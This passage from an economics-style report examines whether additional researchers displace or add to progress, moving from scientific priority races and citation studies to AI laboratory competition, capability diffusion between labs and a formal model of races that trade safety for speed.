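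But Lena can't apply the second figure directly, because the losing teams in the study had already deposited a structure and so had done most of the work before the race ended. A biologist who heard about a rival after six months and gave up would not be in the data. If Lena is eight years from finishing when her rival publishes, she is more like that biologist, and she may never have a second proof to publish.

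A second result is also more useful in some subjects than in others. Two teams may capture the same protein in slightly different states, and biologists can then check one structure against the other. In mathematics, a second proof by the same method adds much less. Coming second might therefore hurt mathematicians more than structural biologists, though we can't estimate how much more from Hill and Stein's figures.

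Their study does show that researchers can be too afraid of losing, even in a field where races are common and everyone knows the rules. A team with a nearly finished structure should usually write it up, and a student should not assume that three years' work is worthless when another laboratory publishes first.

### Playing against Tiger Woods

A stronger rival could also harm people by making them try less hard. In the contest model described earlier, Lena cut her effort by a quarter when her rival became stronger. This is hard to check in research because nobody records how hard a mathematician thinks, so economists have looked for the effect in sport.

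In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he missed. She found that good players took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when he played, and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect was larger when Woods was playing well, which fits the idea that his rivals had less hope of winning and so tried less hard.

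However, Woods tended to choose important tournaments on difficult courses, where everyone takes more strokes. Brown adjusted for this, but she was looking for a tiny effect. A golfer takes about 280 strokes in a four-round tournament, so 0.8 strokes is roughly 0.3%. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support her finding, so the golf study is weak evidence.

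Even a secure result from golf would apply to only part of the problem, because golf has almost no building blocks. A golfer can't use Woods's last shot to improve his own. The prizes are also fixed in advance, so golf is close to a pure contest, where a stronger rival should discourage people most. If the effect there is too small for economists to agree that it exists, researchers who have already committed to a problem may not reduce their effort much either.

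The life scientists who stayed out of famous people's subfields were deciding whether to enter at all, while the golfers had already travelled to the tournament. In the contest model, a strong rival matters more at the entry stage.

### Overlap, collaboration and posts

Lena can judge how much her rival will affect her from how close their work is, but not whether he will help or harm her. That seems to have depended on whether people worked with the stronger researcher or competed with him.

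This seems to favor collaborating with stronger researchers, but not everyone can, because leading scientists choose their co-authors and have time for only so many. The studies compare people who had a strong collaborator with people who did not, or with the same people after they lost one. None assigned strong collaborators at random, so a researcher whom the strongest scientists would have turned down may gain less than the averages suggest.

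The number of posts explains much of what remains. It explains why young mathematicians without secure jobs suffered so much more than their elders, even though both groups faced the same intellectual competition from the émigrés. It may also explain much of the difference between the mathematicians and the chemists. It is less useful for explaining why outsiders avoided the subfields of famous life scientists. Most of those outsiders already had posts and grants elsewhere, and the famous scientists' reputations seem to have been enough to keep them away.

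A young researcher worried about a stronger rival should therefore find out whether her field is hiring. If universities are adding posts, the rival may bring students, money and attention that she can share. If there are more candidates than posts, she could learn a great deal from him and still end up without a job. An older colleague with a permanent post can learn the same things and lose very little.

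The studies provide much less evidence about what she would contribute by staying. They count papers, patents and citations. If a mathematician published two fewer papers in the 1990s, two theorems may have been lost, or someone else may have soon proved them. To find out, someone would have to track whether the missing theorems ever appeared, as well as what happened to the mathematicians.

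## Does progress depend on a few exceptional people or on many?

A broader version of the displacement argument doesn't depend on a rival. If a few exceptional people make nearly all scientific progress, Lena should be discouraged unless she is one of them. People who hoped to build advanced AI argued about this long before the field had much money, and some of them made predictions that we can now check.

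### Geniuses and the mob

*Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky's 2008 follow-up to his essay on Jaynes and Conway, ranks the people who were then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match human minds across the board. He put the typical person at an AGI conference slightly above the typical person at an ordinary AI conference, but well below the big names of mainstream AI, such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. Over lunch, he learned that one man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation was a creationist.

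Yudkowsky's explanation was that the field of AGI selected for people who misjudged its difficulty. McCarthy had tried to build a general AI in the early days, when nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as able as Norvig could see how hard it was and chose problems he could solve. In Yudkowsky's view, the people left in AGI lacked the minimum ability the problem required but worked on it anyway.

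Yudkowsky still thought that researchers with no hope of solving the problem alone mattered as a group. No single one of them worried him, but he feared "the mob", whose members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks until they had a general AI that nobody controlled. Natural selection had produced human intelligence in much the same way, by keeping lucky successes. So each of these researchers could still help bring about such an AI, though he thought the result would be a disaster.

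In the comments, the economist James Miller replied that most of the benefits of innovation come from gradual improvements. For those, he would rather have 50 people who could barely earn a master's degree in chemistry than one person as clever as Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman answered that he wouldn't be surprised if the best programmers were 50 times as productive as barely competent ones. He also distinguished two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants will do better than six geniuses. The second is that 2,000 passable programmers will do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and Miller pointed out that the assistants contribute either way. If 200 assistants are worth more than two extra geniuses, each assistant is worth more than a hundredth of a genius on average.

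Ben Goertzel, who organised the AGI conferences, doubted that Yudkowsky could judge people who thought very differently from him. Nobody yet knew how to build a general AI, so nobody knew which kind of ability it would take.

Five years later Chris Hallquist argued the other side in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013). He was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought a small organisation like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had said he thought AI needed very bright people with the freedom to explore, and that he didn't see it as a problem to throw "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at.

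Hallquist suspected that people give lone geniuses too much credit. The philosopher Saul Kripke claimed that he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atomic bomb, which took a project of more than 100,000 people. Scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes, but the one for the Higgs boson went to two theorists and to none of the many experimenters who found it. These examples show that large groups do things no individual could, but not that each member was hard to replace. Most of the 100,000 people on the bomb project, for example, were construction and plant workers.

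Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, conceded in the comments that he suspected the easiest way to build AGI was to throw people and computing power at it and let the resulting "Kludge AI" stumble into improving itself. But he thought such an AI would very probably be unsafe. He hoped a small group with unusual philosophical skill could get to a safe design first, because Google and the hedge funds weren't looking for that skill. A commenter asked how anyone would measure this skill, and why MIRI would be better at finding it than IBM. Muehlhauser also said he didn't think the most likely good outcome involved MIRI building most of a safe AI itself.

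### Whose work gets used

Scientists had a comforting answer to this kind of ranking. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed in good part through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. Sociologists later gave the name "Ortega hypothesis" to the idea that great advances rest on a mass of modest ones. (Ortega himself gave geniuses the main part, and thought ordinary workers could be useful because geniuses had given them a framework to work in.)

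The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea on physicists in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to the blog Nintil, people in the top nine departments made up 21% of physicists but received 60% of the citations, and people with at least one award made up 26% but received 70%. Less distinguished papers also cited mostly the elite. Of the articles Physical Review published in 1963, 47% were cited at most once in the 1966 citation index.

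The Coles asked whether physics could advance as fast with far fewer physicists. The science journalist Bernard Dixon went further in *Shoddy research* (1972), telling Spectator readers that many papers "are read by no one else" but their authors. Citation counts can't show that, because a paper that nobody cites may still have saved a dozen people from trying the same failed experiment.

To conclude from citations that the profession could be smaller, the Coles also had to argue that the less-cited physicists were easy to replace. They said that many people could have done the work of someone whom Murray Gell-Mann cited once, but that Gell-Mann would be hard to replace. Yet other people independently made two of Gell-Mann's own discoveries. Yuval Ne'eman found the same scheme for classifying particles in 1961, and George Zweig proposed quarks in 1964. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) concludes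 from large-scale citation data that Merton was right to see breakthroughs as multiples. But it relies on citation patterns to show that two papers could have replaced each other, and these are weaker evidence than finding two people who made the same discovery. If the study is right, the elite are more replaceable than the Coles thought, and a small share of the citations is a poorer measure of how much a person adds.

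The largest later test again supported the view that progress depends on an elite. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) examined more than 860,000 papers from 2003 and the earlier papers they cited. In all four broad fields they studied, the most cited papers drew more heavily on other highly cited papers than the rest did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. Because scientists might simply cite whatever is already famous, they repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which had hardly had time to become famous, and found nearly the same pattern.

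Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged that even the top papers cited much middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it. For example, a drug trial may depend on both a famous theory with thousands of citations and an obscure measurement of a safe dose with only six.

Citations are also a poor record of what scientists used. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) traced references within the literature on the Ortega hypothesis and found the same errors passing from one paper to the next. Some writers had evidently cited works they hadn't opened. Scientists also use ideas without citing them. According to *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023), the more widely scientists use an idea, the more likely they are to mention it without citing its source. Counting those mentions would make the elite look even more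 dominant, while counting the contributions of technicians and instrument makers, whom papers rarely cite, would make the elite look less dominant.

Stephen Cole, one of the two brothers, later found evidence against his own suggestion. In *Little science, big science revisited*, he and G. S. Meyer (1985) followed physicists who became assistant professors in American departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. If most of the extra people hired in the boom had contributed nothing, a smaller proportion of new physicists would have published work that anyone cited in their first three years. The proportion stayed roughly constant, so twice as many new physicists meant about twice as many who contributed something. One citation is a very weak test of contribution, though, and nearly half of those hired between 1963 and 1965 did not meet it in 11 years.

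The result matters because each newcomer can have good reason to try even if contributions are very unequal. Suppose 5 out of every 100 new physicists will do nearly all the important work. If nobody can tell in advance which five, hiring only 50 loses half the progress on average, and each newcomer has a one-in-twenty chance of being one of them. If departments can pick out the five, they can turn away the other 95 and lose very little progress. In 1972 the Coles thought departments could recognise talent well enough to do this. If they were right, the proportion of physicists whose work was cited should have risen when hiring shrank, but it didn't. Some of the most promising students may have left physics because there were so few jobs, which would also explain this.

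So Lena can't infer from the inequality alone that she won't matter. She would need to know something about herself that separates her from the five, and know it early enough to affect her choice.

### Larger teams

Hallquist's claim that advances increasingly come from big groups has better support than his examples suggest. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) analysed about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. Over 45 years, the average number of authors on a science and engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In the 1950s, people working alone still wrote more than their share of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper in science and engineering was about six times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

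Larger teams have more friends and students to cite them, and strong researchers may attract more collaborators, so team size may not be what makes the work better. A long list of authors also doesn't show how many of them had the ideas. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) found that small teams more often produced work that later scientists cited instead of the earlier work it built on, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. If that holds generally, small and large teams depend on each other, because large teams develop ideas that small teams start.

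### How much does one more researcher add?

Economists describe the output of a whole field with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is above 0, past ideas make new ones easier to find, on balance. If it is below 0, the easy ideas are gone and the rest are harder to find.

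Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 1,000 ideas a year, so the average is one each. Hiring ten more raises *L* by 1%, which raises *L*^λ by about λ%. If λ is 0.75, the field gains about 7.5 ideas, or 0.75 for each new person. If λ is 0.25, it gains about 2.5, or 0.25 each. In general, the extra output from one more researcher is

λ × *c* × *L*^(λ−1) × *A*^φ

which is λ times the average output per researcher.

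| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Added by one more average researcher, as a share of the average | 75% | 25% |
| Output if the number of researchers doubles | 1.68 times | 1.19 times |
| Researchers needed to double the output | 2.5 times as many | 16 times as many |

This quantifies displacement across a whole field. Each researcher gets credit for one idea a year on average, but if λ is 0.25, the field would produce only a quarter of an idea less per year without her. In the formula, duplication reduces every researcher's contribution by the same proportion, even a genius's, so someone half as productive as the average adds half as much, and someone five times as productive adds five times as much.

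The other exponent, φ, determines how growth in *A* affects later research. If *A* doubles and φ is 0.5, the same researchers produce 1.41 times as many ideas a year, as the building-blocks argument predicts. If φ is −2, they produce only a quarter as many. That would be displacement over time, because earlier researchers would have taken ideas that later ones could have found.

Yudkowsky and Hallquist were disagreeing about these two exponents, though neither put it that way in the exchange. Hallquist quoted Yudkowsky as saying that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, since real progress seemed to continue at a steady pace while the profession grew enormously. One of Yudkowsky's explanations was that some discoveries have to wait for others, however many people are available, which means a low λ. Hallquist agreed that extra time helps more than extra people,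 but he gave more weight to the idea that the problems were getting harder, which means a low φ.

The historical record can't easily settle this. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and knowledge grows by a steady 1%. For the growth of knowledge to stay steady, the boost from more researchers must exactly offset the drag from harder problems:

λ × 4% = (1 − φ) × 1%

To fit the same history, φ must be −3 if λ is 1, and 0 if λ is 0.25. A new researcher adds as much as the average one in the first case, and a quarter as much in the second.

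The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. Research productivity had fallen similarly in crops and medicine. These findings support Hallquist on one point. The chip maker Intel had to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace, and he had guessed that this was typical of science, while Yudkowsky thought it wasn't.

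But Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, so any duplication shows up as ideas getting harder to find. On that assumption, φ is about −2.1 for the economy and 0.8 for chips. The two values differ partly because progress is measured in different units. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while productivity grew by less than 2%.

Newer work has mostly shown how little anyone knows. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several statistical methods on cases ranging from national productivity to software, and stressed the need for much better data. Much of the debate is about the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which is roughly how many times knowledge doubles each time total research effort doubles. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of about 0.3 for the American economy. For AI software, *How Quick and Big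 Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from about 0.4 to 3.6. Lena needs to know λ, and even an exact value for the ratio wouldn't be enough to determine it.

To measure λ separately, economists would need cases in which the number of researchers jumps but the stock of knowledge doesn't. The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians comes close. The total number of papers hardly rose, which suggests a low λ. But the mathematicians also brought new knowledge, and the journals had limited space, so this case can't settle the value of λ either.

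### How the predictions fared

AlexNet, a 2012 system that recognised objects in photographs, convinced most researchers to take neural networks seriously. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017 eight people, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, and teams grew larger after that.

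| System | Year of paper | Named authors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | about 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | more than 3,000 |

The lists aren't strictly comparable, because some companies name only the researchers and others name nearly everyone who helped. But the last list would be longer than the first under any plausible way of counting.

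Yudkowsky's account of the mob in *Above-Average AI Scientists* describes part of this well. The transformer used attention, a technique that academics had added to translation systems in 2014, and researchers elsewhere soon improved on the transformer. For years anyone could read the papers and copy the tricks. But the people involved weren't mostly ordinary. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet team, later won a Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by saying that a breakthrough might repopulate the field with people of Norvig's calibre. He had also allowed for exceptions within the small AGI field. Shane Legg, a member of that field who had helped to popularise the term AGI, turned out to matter a great deal, co-founding the laboratory DeepMind in 2010.

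Hallquist was right that large organisations would build the leading systems, though of his two examples, only Google became a leading builder, and the Department of Defense did not. He would also have had trouble predicting OpenAI, which had only a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and beat a company hundreds of times its size to a popular product. Microsoft supplied the computers that made this possible. Because a small number of people had access to a very large organisation's equipment, the case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument.

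Muehlhauser's description of the easiest path came closest to what companies did, but his hope of outpacing it failed. MIRI reported in 2020 that the main research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and to warning the public. Muehlhauser had also mentioned Paul Christiano as a gifted young mathematician who had entered the field because of technical questions about AI safety. In 2017 Christiano, Legg and four others published a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used that approach to make ChatGPT. So the rare skill was valuable, but it had its effect mostly through the large laboratories that Muehlhauser had hoped to outpace.

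*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models over about a decade came from using more computing power, and the rest from better methods. On that estimate, Yudkowsky's remark about warm computers looks wrong, at least for the systems companies have built so far.

The contributions of computing power and ideas are harder to separate than those percentages suggest. According to earlier estimates, better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. They then compared the transformer with the design it replaced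 and found that its advantage grew with the amount of computing power used. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

Eight authors introduced the transformer, which is about as strong as evidence gets for the importance of a few people. It doesn't show that those eight were irreplaceable. Others had already developed attention, and a few weeks earlier a team at Facebook had published a translation system that also dropped slow, word-by-word processing, though it used a different replacement. The transformer doesn't fit the picture of the lone genius either. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius*, a later forum post defending that picture, opens with John Steinbeck's claim that a group can extend a creation but never invents anything. But the eight said that they had contributed equally, and they listed themselves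 in random order. Their idea would also have looked like a modest improvement without the chips and data centres, built by thousands of other people, that revealed its full value.

In 2008 Miller wrote that the best way to judge differences in productivity is to look at salaries, and he wondered whether a pure engineer ever earned 50 times what an average one did. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old AI researcher about $250 million over four years. That is about $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the pay of an engineer who earns $500,000.

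By Miller's test, the exceptional few are worth that much more. But Meta planned to spend at least $66 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and other equipment. A researcher who made that equipment 0.1% more useful would have covered his pay for the year. An engineer who kept 0.1% more of the machines running would have added about as much value, but earned far less because Meta could have replaced the engineer more easily.

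## The race toward advanced AI

Companies that spend this much on people and machines still struggle to keep what they learn secret. A follower can gain from a leader's published methods, its model's answers, the trained model itself if the leader releases it, or just the news that the model works. These gains have often let followers match a leading model within months.

### How followers caught up

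The best-studied case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to build similar models, using public documents and the views of about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published a model of nearly the same quality in May 2022. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried to copy it but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

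DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. According to Cottier, they had not realized that a model like GPT-3 would be very useful, or that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. For them, GPT-3 was mainly proof that such a model was feasible. Smaller groups needed more than that proof. EleutherAI probably saved about a month by copying the training settings in OpenAI's paper, but it probably lost two months because nobody had released suitable training code. Meta lost only about two weeks for the same reason.

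Money mattered more than any of this. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million two years later, helped by better chips. He was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or independent group had, on its own, built a publicly known model of this kind. So the building blocks in OpenAI's paper were mostly useful to companies that were already rich.

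These are rough estimates from a handful of cases. OpenAI's paper also delivered the news and the training details together, so Cottier had to judge which mattered more. He thought that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have taken about six months to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the regularities it was based on, but his 90% range was 1 to 18 months.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a follower can catch up even when the leader publishes much less. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. But it kept the details secret and hid o1's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which reasoned about as well.

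*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model by having it write 16 answers to each question and using a program to check which were right. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, weighting each answer by how many standard deviations it was from the average. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The first version had no written examples of good reasoning to copy, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

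DeepSeek's researchers had published this way of scoring answers in early 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1, so they can't have got it from o1. But o1 did give them evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning would work well for long, careful reasoning. This was both a general idea and a proof of feasibility, and it showed them where to use their computing time. It is unclear how many months this saved, since they were already working in that direction.

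DeepSeek then gave later researchers a lot to build on. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described the method in Nature. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run or change it. It also trained several smaller models on R1's answers, which improved their reasoning, and released those too.

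Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Laboratories often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

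DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may have been enough to matter. DeepSeek had trained the part of R1's system that judged helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers, and Anthropic says that some of the exchanges asked Claude to grade answers in a similar way. However, Anthropic was accusing its competitors, and in the same post it used the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It also did not estimate how much worse the three laboratories' models would have been without Claude.

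A leading laboratory can keep its methods and weights secret and try to control who uses its model. But it can't sell a product without revealing that the product works, so others learn that the technology is feasible.

### How far behind they are

Researchers now regularly measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and published its comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

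| Measured by | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many subjects | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's first figure depends on a lenient test. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model scored higher in more than 95% of Epoch AI's resamples. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

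AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would match them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was an early test. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models.

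The true lag is probably longer than these averages. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which suggests that their developers may train more heavily for public ones. Leading laboratories also don't always release their best models. On the other hand, the newsletter Interconnects objects that the standard comparisons run models in very simple setups instead of in the coding tools they were trained to use.

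A follower that is four months behind may be copying the leader, or it may be doing the same work independently after a later start. Test results would look the same in both cases, but the leader's responsibility for what the follower builds is very different.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Someone who thinks that advanced AI may arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe would count a follower's gain as a harm, though this report has so far counted it as a benefit. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability between the best closed models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. If the best closed models can find a weakness in a bank's software today, the bank has about four to seven months to fix it before criminals can download a model that finds it too. Anything that helps followers catch up shortens that time.

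The displacement argument also changes when the work is dangerous. Lena could use it as a reason to stop working on her conjecture, because a stronger mathematician would prove it anyway. A laboratory building something dangerous can use it as a reason to continue, arguing that others will build the same thing anyway, so its own work does no extra harm and may do some good if it is more careful than they are.

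The founders of the leading laboratories have made roughly this argument. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic describes its own position as a calculated bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders.

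The philosopher Bernard Williams described the same choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will work much harder at it. Williams thought that anyone who judged the choice only by its results would have to tell George to take the job, and that this left out something important about George, whose life and convictions were at stake. The colleague's advice is also weak because George would have to know that the other man exists, that he would take the job, and that the laboratory wouldn't have hired them both. Williams set this problem aside by the way he described the case.

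The last of these matters most for AI, because a new laboratory doesn't take another's place. In the race model that described Lena and her rival, suppose each laboratory would take 4 years on average to build advanced AI alone. Two equal laboratories have a combined rate of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 a year, so one of them builds it after 2 years on average. A third raises the rate to 3/4 and shortens the average wait to 1.33 years. The third laboratory therefore brings advanced AI forward by eight months on average, even though one of the other two would probably build it first.

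| Laboratories | Average wait for the first arrival | Brought forward by the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | |
| 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months | 16 days |

As more laboratories compete, each has a better excuse for staying in the race, because its leaving would delay advanced AI by less. With ten competing, any one of them can truthfully say that its leaving would cause a delay of only 16 days. But if nine of them left, the delay would be 43 months.

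The excuse that the technology was coming anyway may also have helped increase the number of competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Each group could use the excuse, and each added another competitor. In the model, increasing the number of laboratories from one to four cuts the average wait from four years to one.

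The model assumes that laboratories are equal, which they are not, and that a newcomer brings its own people and machines. If Anthropic had only used researchers and chips that OpenAI would have used otherwise, the combined rate might not have changed. This is the laboratories' best reply, since skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce. But new companies attract investors' money, which in time pays for more chips and draws more people into the field. The model also assumes that laboratories learn nothing from each other, which the history of GPT-3 and R1 contradicts.

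### A more careful competitor

A careful laboratory would say that what matters is who builds advanced AI, as well as when. Suppose either of two existing laboratories would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it came first, while a third, more careful one would have a 5% chance. If the careful laboratory joins, it has a one-in-three chance of being first, and the overall risk becomes

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 15%

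So joining lowers the risk by a quarter if nothing else changes, but it also gives the world eight fewer months to prepare. Suppose safety research reduces every laboratory's risk by 15% each year. Then the risk is about 15% without the careful laboratory and about 12% with it, so joining still helps. If the newcomer is only slightly more careful than the others, with a starting risk of 15% instead of 5%, the risk is about 15% whether it joins or not. In that case, joining does harm if safety research reduces risk any faster than 15% a year.

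The case for joining the race depends on how much more careful the newcomer is than existing laboratories, and nearly every founder will believe their own laboratory is much more careful. Founders may also become less careful once they have investors to satisfy and rivals close behind.

The other two may also react. If a third competitor made them cut corners, raising their risk from 20% to more than 27.5%, the overall risk would be higher than if the careful laboratory had never joined, even ignoring the lost time.

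### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reaction. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

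A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1 and the best team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. That would give the second team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing for certain. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins the race, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

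In general the leader's safety level is

*s* = lead / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the same lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. The second team could still overtake by dropping to 0.3, but it does equally well by letting the leader win, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so

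*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

again up to a maximum of 1. In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the overall chance of disaster for each case. With an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
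|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk in this example because it gives teams reasons to take fewer precautions. A team that knows it is weak can only win that way, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. Two teams that know nothing do best by being completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues call this added risk from knowledge an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when each also knows the other's.

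Extra teams usually raise the risk too, as the table shows. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

Public rankings like Epoch AI's show every laboratory roughly how close its rivals are, which moves the real race closer to the last column of the table. If a follower copies the leader's model and halves the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level also halves. A careful laboratory in the lead can therefore be safe only if its lead is long enough or its rivals don't much mind losing. If it is barely ahead, it has to either hurry like the others or accept that a less careful laboratory will win.

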